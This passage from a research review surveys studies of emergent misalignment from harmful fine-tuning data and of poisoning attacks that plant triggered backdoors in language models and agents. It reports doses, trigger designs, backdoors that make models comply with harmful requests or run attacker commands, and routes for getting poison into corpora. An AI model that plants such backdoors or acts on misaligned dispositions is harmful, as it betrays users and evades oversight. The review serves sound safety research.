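Linear interpolation between neighboring doses gives the share of harmful data that produces a shift of each size in Qwen. With reasoning off, the self-interest score falls by 4.7 points at 25 percent harmful data and by 15.0 at 50 percent, so the drop reaches 10 points at 25 + 25 × (10 − 4.7)/(15.0 − 4.7), or about 38 percent. The same calculation gives the other entries.

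| Behavior | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, reasoning off | 16% | 28% | 43% | 57% |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | 26% | 38% | 58% | 74% |
| Oversight, reasoning off | 58% | 75% | not reached | not reached |
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 83% | 95% | not reached | not reached |
| Medical advice, reasoning on | 93% | not reached | not reached | not reached |

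With reasoning off, the behavior that the data taught directly changes first, then self-interest, then oversight. Each entry estimates an upper bound on the breakdown function, because Kaplan chose the harmful answers at random. Every training set had 6,000 examples, so a dose of 38 percent is about 2,300 harmful answers and 75 percent is 4,500. Because the size of the training set never varied, the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of harmful answers matters.

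Extrapolating from the slope at low doses would have given a different result. Between 0 and 25 percent harmful data, the self-interest score falls by 4.7 points, or 0.188 points per percentage point, and a straight line with that slope reaches a 10-point drop only at 53 percent. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the 4.7-point drop is not distinguishable from zero. Its 90 percent interval runs from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 0.3, so the line could reach a 10-point drop at a dose as low as 27 percent, or never reach it.

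Much of the bend in the curve comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. The share of aligned self-interest answers fell from 87.8 percent with no harmful data to 44.8 percent with all harmful data, a drop of 2.18 in log-odds. If each percentage point of harmful data caused an equal part of that drop, the share would fall by 7.1, 17.1, 29.5 and 37.6 points at 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent harmful data, all within 2.5 points of the measured drops. Extrapolating from the 25 percent result alone still works poorly, since it predicts 47 percent in log-odds instead of 53.

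Other entries are uncertain too. Kaplan trained only one model for most shares of harmful data. The model with 75 percent harmful data lost 30.4 points on self-interest in the main experiment with reasoning off, but only 20.9 and 22.9 points in two later tests. Its oversight losses were 10.1, 10.5 and 15.1 points. Based on the 15.1-point loss, it would take about 65 percent harmful data, instead of 75, to lower oversight by 10 points.

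The effect also depends on the kind of harmful data. With 100 percent harmful data, risky financial advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points, compared with 31 for medical advice. In Qwen with reasoning on, medical advice lowered the score more, by 12 points compared with 6. Which behavior changes most may also depend on the share of harmful data. A second grader rated answers from 1 to 7. With reasoning off and 75 percent harmful data, the average rating fell by 1.74 for self-interest and 1.43 for harmful requests. At 100 percent, it fell by 2.28 for self-interest and 3.09 for harmful requests. The test used only 35 harmful requests, so this reversal could be noise.

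### What reasoning hides

With reasoning on, Qwen looked almost unaffected until 90 percent of its training answers were harmful, but its activations had already changed at lower shares. Kaplan measured how far they had moved along a direction associated with seeking power and found 20 percent of the full shift when 25 percent of the answers were harmful, 49 percent at 50 percent and 71 percent at 75 percent. Such measurements need a control, because training on correct advice alone caused a shift about twice as large as the further shift that harmful content added.

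A little reasoning hid most of the change. When reasoning was capped at 256 tokens, which usually cut it off mid-thought, the model trained at 75 percent lost 4.7 points on self-interest, compared with 20.9 without reasoning. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or one repeated sentence, the loss was about 15 points, compared with 23 without filler, but this difference was significant in only one of four comparisons.

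Kaplan offers three explanations for the smaller loss with reasoning on. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also make the model draw on its earlier safety training again. And it raises all the models' scores, which leaves less room for differences near the top. Log-odds can be used to estimate this last effect roughly. With reasoning off, the 75 percent dose lowered the log-odds of an aligned answer by 1.68. With reasoning on, the starting rate was 96.6 percent, and the same reduction in log-odds would lower it by about 12 points. Kaplan measured a loss of 1.2 points, so the high starting rate could explain roughly 60 percent of the gap between that and the 30.4-point loss with reasoning off.

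At the 75 percent dose, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model did not seem to reach a harmful position in its reasoning and then conceal it in its answer.

The sudden drop at 90 percent is less certain than the hiding itself. It rests on single training runs, and scores differed by up to 3 points between servers. Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked the question again. When a limit of 4,096 tokens cut the reasoning short instead, scores fell by 4.4 points at the 75 percent dose, so the true curve may be more gradual.

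### Doses in other experiments

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time and varied the share of bad data. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75 percent of the code was insecure.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, to find a feature that is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity had risen substantially at 5 percent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

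A model trained on a small share of harmful data may give normal answers only because the test questions are too unlike its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in every mixture with up to 90 percent insecure code. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent with 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent with 90 percent. A 10-point shift therefore took no more than 20 percent insecure code with this prompt, while even 90 percent was not enough on the standard questions. On some questions, the rate fell as the share of insecure code rose.

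Wang and colleagues did find mild misalignment on ordinary questions when 75 percent of the training data was insecure code. Their clean examples were secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues used conversations, which resemble the test questions and may counteract the harmful data more directly. The two groups also graded answers differently.

The share of harmful data is a crude measure of its influence on a model, because some harmful examples have more effect than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses data attribution to show that sorting examples into benign and malign is too simple to explain emergent misalignment.

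The form of an answer may change at lower doses of corrupted data than its content. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models with at most 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 instructions, corrupting 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the answers. When a quarter of the training answers were reversed, by letter or by word, the models reversed nearly all of their own. This is odd, since a model that copied the mixture faithfully would reverse only a quarter of its answers. Scaria and colleagues also reversed each answer back before grading its accuracy, so a normal answer would have counted as wrong. When instructions were paired with unrelated answers, accuracy fell gradually from about 80 percent to zero as the dose rose. Because the study measured form and accuracy, its results are at best indirect evidence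 about values.

Some models hardly change even when the share of harmful data is 100%. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both of two training runs, and three others did so in one. Training on reckless medical advice, however, affected all 12. Larger models tended to shift more, with a correlation between size and shift of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice.

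Misalignment also depends on the number of training steps. After 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the insecure-coding task without significant misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the task learning. Early stopping never worked for medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the overlap between reckless advice and the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

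### Reversing the change

A small amount of good data can undo the visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues continued training the misaligned GPT-4o on correct examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent with secure code and 0.5 percent with correct health advice. On a broader test, some behaviors were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on correct health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

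Fine-tuning a model on helpful data may leave much of the misalignment caused by earlier harmful data in place. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful chat answers. The models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when prompts contained features of the coding data.

### Whether behaviors move together

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found evidence that behaviors may follow one underlying change inside models, in which case there would be no need to map each behavior's sensitivity separately. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless datasets and tracked the activations along seven directions representing honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction),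 sycophancy and confidence. One combination of these, mainly less harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance across 48 training runs. Overlap between the directions could create such a pattern by itself, but a dominant combination remained after a correction for the overlap.

That shared direction partly reflects fine-tuning in general. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless math problems moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the sensible answers moved the activations 72 percent as far as training on the dangerous ones. Yet across the four models, training on the sensible answers led to misaligned answers at most 0.46 percent of the time,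 compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent for the dangerous ones.

The smaller differences between traits helped detect misalignment. A monitor that used only the shared direction missed 41 of 217 saved models with high misalignment, while one that used all seven numbers missed 4.

Different harmful domains also share some parameters. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing parameters linked to one harmful domain before fine-tuning often reduced the misalignment caused by data from another. Removing random parameters did not reduce it. Neither did removing the parameters behind harmful responses, which suggests that emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests are partly separate problems.

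Tests of behavior show more separation. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark with 3,202 test items for eight behaviors. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items from the same domain as the training data. Since the behaviors start at different rates, they divided each increase by the room left for one:

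$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b'-r_b}{1-r_b},$$

where *r<sub>b</sub>* is the rate of behavior *b* before fine-tuning and *r<sub>b</sub>*′ the rate afterward. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 gives a shift of 0.5. The table shows the average shift over the datasets, first for all eight models together and then for three of them.

| Behavior | Eight models | Ministral-3-14B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
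| Deception | 0.43 | 0.641 | 0.583 | 0.425 |
| Hallucination | 0.27 | 0.730 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | 0.698 | 0.224 | 0.014 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.462 | 0.254 | 0.066 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.644 | 0.162 | 0.046 |
| Dangerous content | 0.17 | 0.643 | 0.105 | 0.032 |
| Sycophancy | 0.14 | 0.438 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.000 |

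Dividing each increase by the room left to rise exaggerates deception's lead over the other behaviors, because the deception rate was already 46 to 70 percent before fine-tuning. For Gemma-4-31B, a shift of 0.425 means an increase of between 13 and 23 percentage points. Even so, deception rose in every model, while the other behaviors barely changed in some.

The models differed as much as the behaviors did. The average shift across all behaviors ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and shift, while Schreiber and Goldstein did. But their correlation for code depends largely on models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion.

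The 104 fine-tuned models also answered the eight questions from Betley's study. A model's rate of misaligned answers predicted its average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

In a preliminary run, Kaplan also found losses concentrated in particular dispositions. A model trained on only harmful advice lost 2.6 points overall across seven dispositions, which was within the noise, but its score fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight. On a later set of new questions, the self-interest loss was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher follows up the largest of several noisy results.

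The internal and behavioral findings conflict less than they seem to. The rate on Betley's eight questions explains about 60 percent of the variance in the EMERGE profiles, so there too, one number captures most of the change. Kaplan's data show both patterns in a single model. At a dose of 75 percent, five internal readings, including those for power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility, had covered 56 to 101 percent of their full shifts. But at the full dose, with reasoning off, self-interest had fallen by 43 points and oversight by only 17. In the slope formula, all behaviors share the same parameter change, but each has its own gradient.

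How much a behavior changes may depend on how close it is to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the average of the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They also found no general direction of misalignment that transfers from one fine-tuned model to another. This is compatible with Nghiem and colleagues' finding that their seven traits describe only a small part of a model's activations.

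Other results also link the affected behaviors to the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, truthfulness or general alignment declined in 15 training runs, but both declined in only 5 of them.

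### Objections to misalignment scores

Odd but harmless training data can also lead to answers that count as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on correct answers that mentioned excrement. On Betley's eight questions, 5.9 percent of the coherent answers were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 percent after training on the answers that mentioned excrement. Another group had reported a similar rate, 4.0 percent, for misaligned code.

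Matched controls address part of this objection. Models trained on the harmless versions of the EMERGE datasets scored near zero, and Kaplan subtracts the effect of correct advice. But a control with ordinary answers doesn't account for how strange the harmful answers are. A 5 percent baseline hardly matters for a 40-point shift, though it could explain many reported rates of a few percent.

Measured misalignment rates also depend on the grader and the threshold. Gupta and colleagues rescored answers from a model trained on legal data. Its misalignment rate was 42.0 percent if an alignment score of exactly 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned, and 26.9 percent if it did not. Averaging over the probabilities the grader gave to each score produced 32.7 percent under either rule. A different grading model raised the rate for the aesthetic dataset from 3.7 to 8.0 percent. Nghiem and colleagues,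 however, found that two graders agreed on which of 36 fine-tuned models were dangerous, so a coarse classification can stay the same when the grader changes, even if exact rates do not.

A grader that misses some harmful answers shrinks the measured difference between a model's scores before and after training. Kaplan argues that a grader's errors cancel when the same grader produces both scores, but this holds for errors that add the same amount to each. Kaplan's grader recognized 77 percent of known harmful medical answers, so the measured rate of 54 percent at the full dose suggests a true rate of about 70 percent.

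Small question sets, such as the eight questions Betley used, add uncertainty that sampling more answers to the same questions can't remove. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability, and the resulting confused answers may look misaligned. In EMERGE, Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift. Its share of coherent answers fell by 23 percentage points, and it lost 6.7 points on tests of ability. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers, so its rates cover only coherent ones. Lost ability can't fully explain the shifts, because Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest shift, 0.306, but lost only 1.7 points on the ability tests.

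Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this objection in a different way, by having models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. None of the four models tested became detectably less accurate on a general knowledge test. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o also made no mistakes on 300 simple lookup tasks with the same answer format, so its extreme ratings do not come from a failure to follow instructions. But secure code also had a large effect, reducing a measure of how consistently a character repeats its answers by 60 percent on average, compared with 75 percent for insecure code. Harmful content therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the lost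 consistency.

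## Poisoning experiments with hidden triggers

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model does. Attackers usually want the change to go unnoticed, and can hide it with a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) list the measures researchers use to judge these attacks. The attack success rate can count any behavior the attacker intended, not only harmful answers. Efficiency relates this rate to the amount of poisoned data, and persistence is how well the behavior survives further training. Almost all published attacks insert or replace text. Fendley and colleagues call poisoning by deletion understudied, so the results may not apply to filters, which only remove documents.

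### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work on pretraining measured the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage or on the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds. The poisoned documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

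Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by having each model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant visibly garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

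The number of poisoned documents required might still grow slowly with the amount of training data. Since 100 were too few and 250 were enough throughout, the number rose by at most a factor of 2.5 while the training data grew by a factor of 43, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If the number grows as a power of the amount of data, the exponent is at most ln 2.5/ln 43, or about 0.24. It would be 1 if the attack needed a fixed share of the data. However, the models grew along with the data, and larger models learn more from each example, which may partly offset the effect of adding data. For any single model size, the data varied only fourfold, so the exponent could be as high as 0.66.

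The same pattern held for a second behavior, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to make this switch in response to a hidden trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack required more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts used for a single update of the parameters. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior.

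### What a constant count does to the breakdown point

The median's breakdown point, the share of the data that must be corrupted to make it arbitrarily wrong, is about one half in any large sample, so the share is a property of the median itself. If a backdoor takes 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, the share depends on the corpus instead. It would be about 0.000003 percent for 15 trillion tokens, assuming the result holds at that scale, and it approaches zero as the corpus grows. The share also approaches zero for a behavior that takes 25,000 documents, so by this classical measure both are as fragile as the mean, even though the second is a hundred times harder to plant.

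The breakdown function still separates the two behaviors if it counts poisoned documents, as the certificates for voting ensembles do. A count is also more useful than a share for planning a defense. A filter that removes 99 percent of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must supply from 250 to 25,000, regardless of corpus size. Each entry in a sensitivity map should therefore include both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus.

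### Backdoors in refusal

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Each training set contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. The rest were harmless instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate, which depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all those without it, so an ordinary refusal test would not have detected the poisoning.

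The experiment always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, so only the number of harmless instructions varied independently. The results therefore show that adding unrelated data does not weaken this backdoor, but the experiment did not test the effect of having many more refusals than poisoned examples.

The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. An attack that made the model switch to German had a success rate above 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a curve they fitted to these runs, making the training set a hundred times larger raises the number needed for 80 percent success by only about a sixth. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more. Dividing it by 16 raised the required number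 from 20 to 90. A figure such as 250 documents therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the behavior.

Later training on clean data weakened these backdoors at very different speeds. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, and the speed depended on how the researchers mixed the poison into the data. In Llama, the refusal backdoor fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training that opposed the planted behavior worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia.

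### Backdoors in agents

Making a model produce gibberish or switch to German is easy to measure but does limited harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behavior in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. The agent was meant to run a program controlled by the attacker when the trigger appeared. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, clean preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

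The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and the other was ordinary text that can occur naturally in a user's request. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the attack succeeded after all the clean training.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
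| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Clean training after the first fine-tuning stage hardly weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate with ordinary text as the trigger was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent at the end. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates at the same stages were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent. The poisoned models matched clean ones on tests of ability and gave the harmful command in at most 0.06 percent of answers to prompts without the trigger.

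The success rates look high partly because of how Hu and colleagues counted. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and recorded a success if at least one contained the harmful command, on the grounds that an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. If every answer has the same chance *p* of containing the command, the expected rate is

$$1-(1-p)^{32},$$

which equals 92.7 percent when *p* is only about 8 percent. If the chance varies between prompts, the average has to be higher than that to give the same result. A single attempt with ordinary text therefore succeeded somewhere between 8 and 93 percent of the time, and one with the rare string between 0.35 and 10.5 percent. Rates from studies that sample one answer per prompt are not comparable with those in the table.

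The form of the poisoned documents also mattered greatly. The table's figures come from the more effective of two designs. With the other design at the same dose, the largest model's final rates were 3.2 percent for ordinary text and zero for the rare string.

Hu and colleagues tested lower doses with the rare string in the largest model, with one training run per dose. The success rate was 20.0 percent at a dose of 0.1 percent, 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent. The difference between the last two is probably noise. The lowest dose amounts to 2,500 documents with about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably planted gibberish. It produced the behavior on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each. The gap could be due to the agent's more complex task or to the clean post-training these models went through first. Either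 way, 250 documents is not a general threshold for planted behaviors.

### Which planted behaviors survive safety training

Behaviors are easier to compare within one study. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted four behaviors separately in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned the same share of the training data for each behavior, 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, and then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

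| Planted behavior | Trigger | Effect after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | On up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models, above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favoring one product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias toward the planted answer |

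Gibberish was the most durable behavior. It persisted at a dose of 0.001 percent, and 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent. Compliance with harmful requests may have disappeared because it was the only behavior that the clean training addressed directly, through safe answers to such requests in the fine-tuning data. But the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so they may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer in the first place, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raise. The refusal backdoor in Llama shows that compliance with harmful requests can be planted when poisoned examples and refusals occur in the same stage of training.

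### Poisoned preference data

Preference data offer another comparison. For Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, the planted behavior was a drop in one quality of the model's answers whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned 5 percent of a preference dataset, trained 22 open models on it, and had a separate reward model score the answers. Averaged over the 22 models, the scores fell by these amounts:

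| Targeted quality | Average drop in points |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.8 |
| Following instructions | 36.9 |
| Truthfulness | 11.9 |
| Honesty | 5.3 |

In every model, the trigger lowered both helpfulness and instruction-following more than it lowered truthfulness or honesty. Without the trigger, scores usually stayed within two points of a clean model's. The ranking may partly reflect how these qualities were measured. An evasive answer can be useless and still honest, so the pairs of answers in the dataset may differ less in honesty than in helpfulness. The reward model may also use a narrower range of scores for honesty. The results are therefore weak evidence that honesty itself is hard to change.

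In a second test, the poisoned data trained models to mention a certain company or political topic. With 3 percent of the data poisoned, the average success rate ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percent across models. Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 percent and fitted an exponential curve, in which each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency of the mention by a fixed factor. Their curves predict small changes when the poisoned share is low, although they conclude that even a little poisoned data can change behavior dramatically. For the model Phi-2 and one of the companies, the factor is about 2.6, so poisoning 0.1 percent of the data would make the mention only about a tenth more frequent. The curve cannot hold at high shares, because for one combination of model and topic it predicts a frequency above 100 percent when 3 percent of the data is poisoned.

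A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not in the training data. When Fu and colleagues linked unhelpful answers to two years in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness fell from about 63 to 27 for those years. It was also low, at 28 and 32, for the two years after those, which had not appeared in training. A developer who finds and removes the exact trigger may therefore leave much of the backdoor in place.

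Some preference attacks need no trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make models mention a chosen company or group favorably or unfavorably, whatever the prompt. They added 3,500 comparisons to one public dataset (about 1 percent of its size) and 2,000 to another (about 4.6 percent). The table shows how often a reward model preferred the planted answer to the one people had originally chosen.

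| Dataset | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% poisoned | 64.7 | 89.8 |
| 4.6% poisoned | 22.2 | 87.8 |

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72 percent, so a standard check would have missed the change. The language model also learned the behavior. In most experiments, one round of training against the poisoned reward model was enough to double the frequency of the wanted answers. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the effect.

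### When the task acts as the trigger

An attacker can also tie a behavior to a type of task. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from a different task. The planted behavior was to work a chosen name, place, animal or year into the answer. In the main experiments, it appeared in an average of 38.8 percent of answers on the targeted task. With the most effective design, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 percent. The behavior appeared in less than 0.5 percent of answers on other tasks.

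Across 864 combinations of model, task and design, model size had almost no relation to the poisoning's success (rank correlation 0.06). Poisoning tended to succeed less often when the requested answer was longer (correlation −0.43), and the choice of task and the number of times the planted content appeared in each poisoned example mattered nearly as much. The average success rate was 43.1 percent with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but 4.7 percent when all parameters were trained. Whether ten examples are enough to plant a given behavior can therefore depend on details such as the training method.

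Model size has no consistent effect across the other studies either. Hu and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on the same amount of data, and attack success rose steadily with size. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for attacks that make a model repeat confidential prompts. In PoisonBench, larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

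### Why a trigger may reduce the dose

Clean data rarely contradict a triggered behavior. Suppose *m* poisoned examples and *c* clean examples show a model what to do in the same situation. If the model simply learned the proportions, the planted behavior would appear there at a rate of

$$\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

If a model copied the proportions in its training data, 250 harmful answers and 10,000 refusals would lead it to answer harmfully 2.4 percent of the time. If all 250 harmful answers follow a trigger that appears nowhere else, the rate for inputs with the trigger can reach 100 percent once the model has learned to recognize it. Adding clean data without the trigger lowers the overall rate of harmful answers when they aren't tied to a trigger, but it doesn't lower the rate for triggered inputs. It may even strengthen the backdoor by teaching the model how to act when the trigger is absent.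 These rates are only a rough guide because models do not copy proportions exactly, as Scaria and colleagues' experiment with reversed answers showed.

Several results support this account. A hundredfold increase in unrelated data barely affected the refusal backdoor in Llama, whereas about 100 opposing examples removed most of the language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In PoisonForge, the ten poisoned examples were the models' only training on the targeted task. The account also fits Qi, Zeng and colleagues' experiment, in which ten harmful examples were enough without any trigger. Nothing else in the fine-tuning set opposed them, and adding refusals to a harmful set prevented most of the damage. The lack of opposing data may matter more than the trigger.

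If so, opinions on a narrow subject should also be easy to plant without a trigger, because few documents discuss it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this with preferences within three pairs of rival companies. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. The table shows how much more the poisoned models preferred the favored company than clean models did, in percentage points.

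| Model size | Dose | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The pretraining results fit the prediction. In the larger model, poisoning one token in 100,000 produced a shift of 11 points, and a hundred times as much poison less than doubled it. The fine-tuning results fit less well, because most of the preference disappeared even though general chat and safety data are unlikely to contain many arguments for the rival companies. The remaining shifts of two or three points may be noise, since the test had only 20 held-out questions for each pair. Zhang and colleagues did find a lasting bias, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and a different set of comparisons.

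Other results also show that a behavior can fail or fade even when no training data contradicts it. The switch to German weakened under ordinary pretraining, and PoisonForge's attack mostly failed when all parameters were trained. In the agent experiments, the rare string worked far less often than the ordinary text did, though it should have been the better trigger because it does not occur in ordinary text. However, the test placed the rare string inside an unrelated task, where the user's request competed with it.

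The lack of opposing data therefore explains why adding clean data so often fails to weaken a backdoor, but not how many examples it takes to plant one or how long it lasts. The evidence comparing backdoors with changes in general conduct is also indirect. In Kaplan's experiment, lowering the self-interest score by 10 points took about 2,300 harmful answers among 6,000, far more than the 100 examples used to plant Llama's refusal backdoor. But the two experiments used different behaviors and models, and Kaplan's harmful answers did not directly teach the behavior the test measured. To isolate the trigger's effect, researchers would need matched training runs that plant the same behavior with and without a trigger.

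### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Evidence from outside the laboratory addresses whether poisoned data could reach a training corpus, but not how it has affected models in use. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 percent of Wikipedia in time for the changes to appear in the copies that developers download. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the altered text would make up as much as 0.27 percent of one widely used open corpus, a larger share than they poisoned in their own experiments.

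Graf and colleagues made a similar estimate for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from a web crawl. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with test content and ran the pages through an open data pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the corpus, so placing 250 comments would take roughly 190,000 attempts. None of the advertisements survived text extraction.

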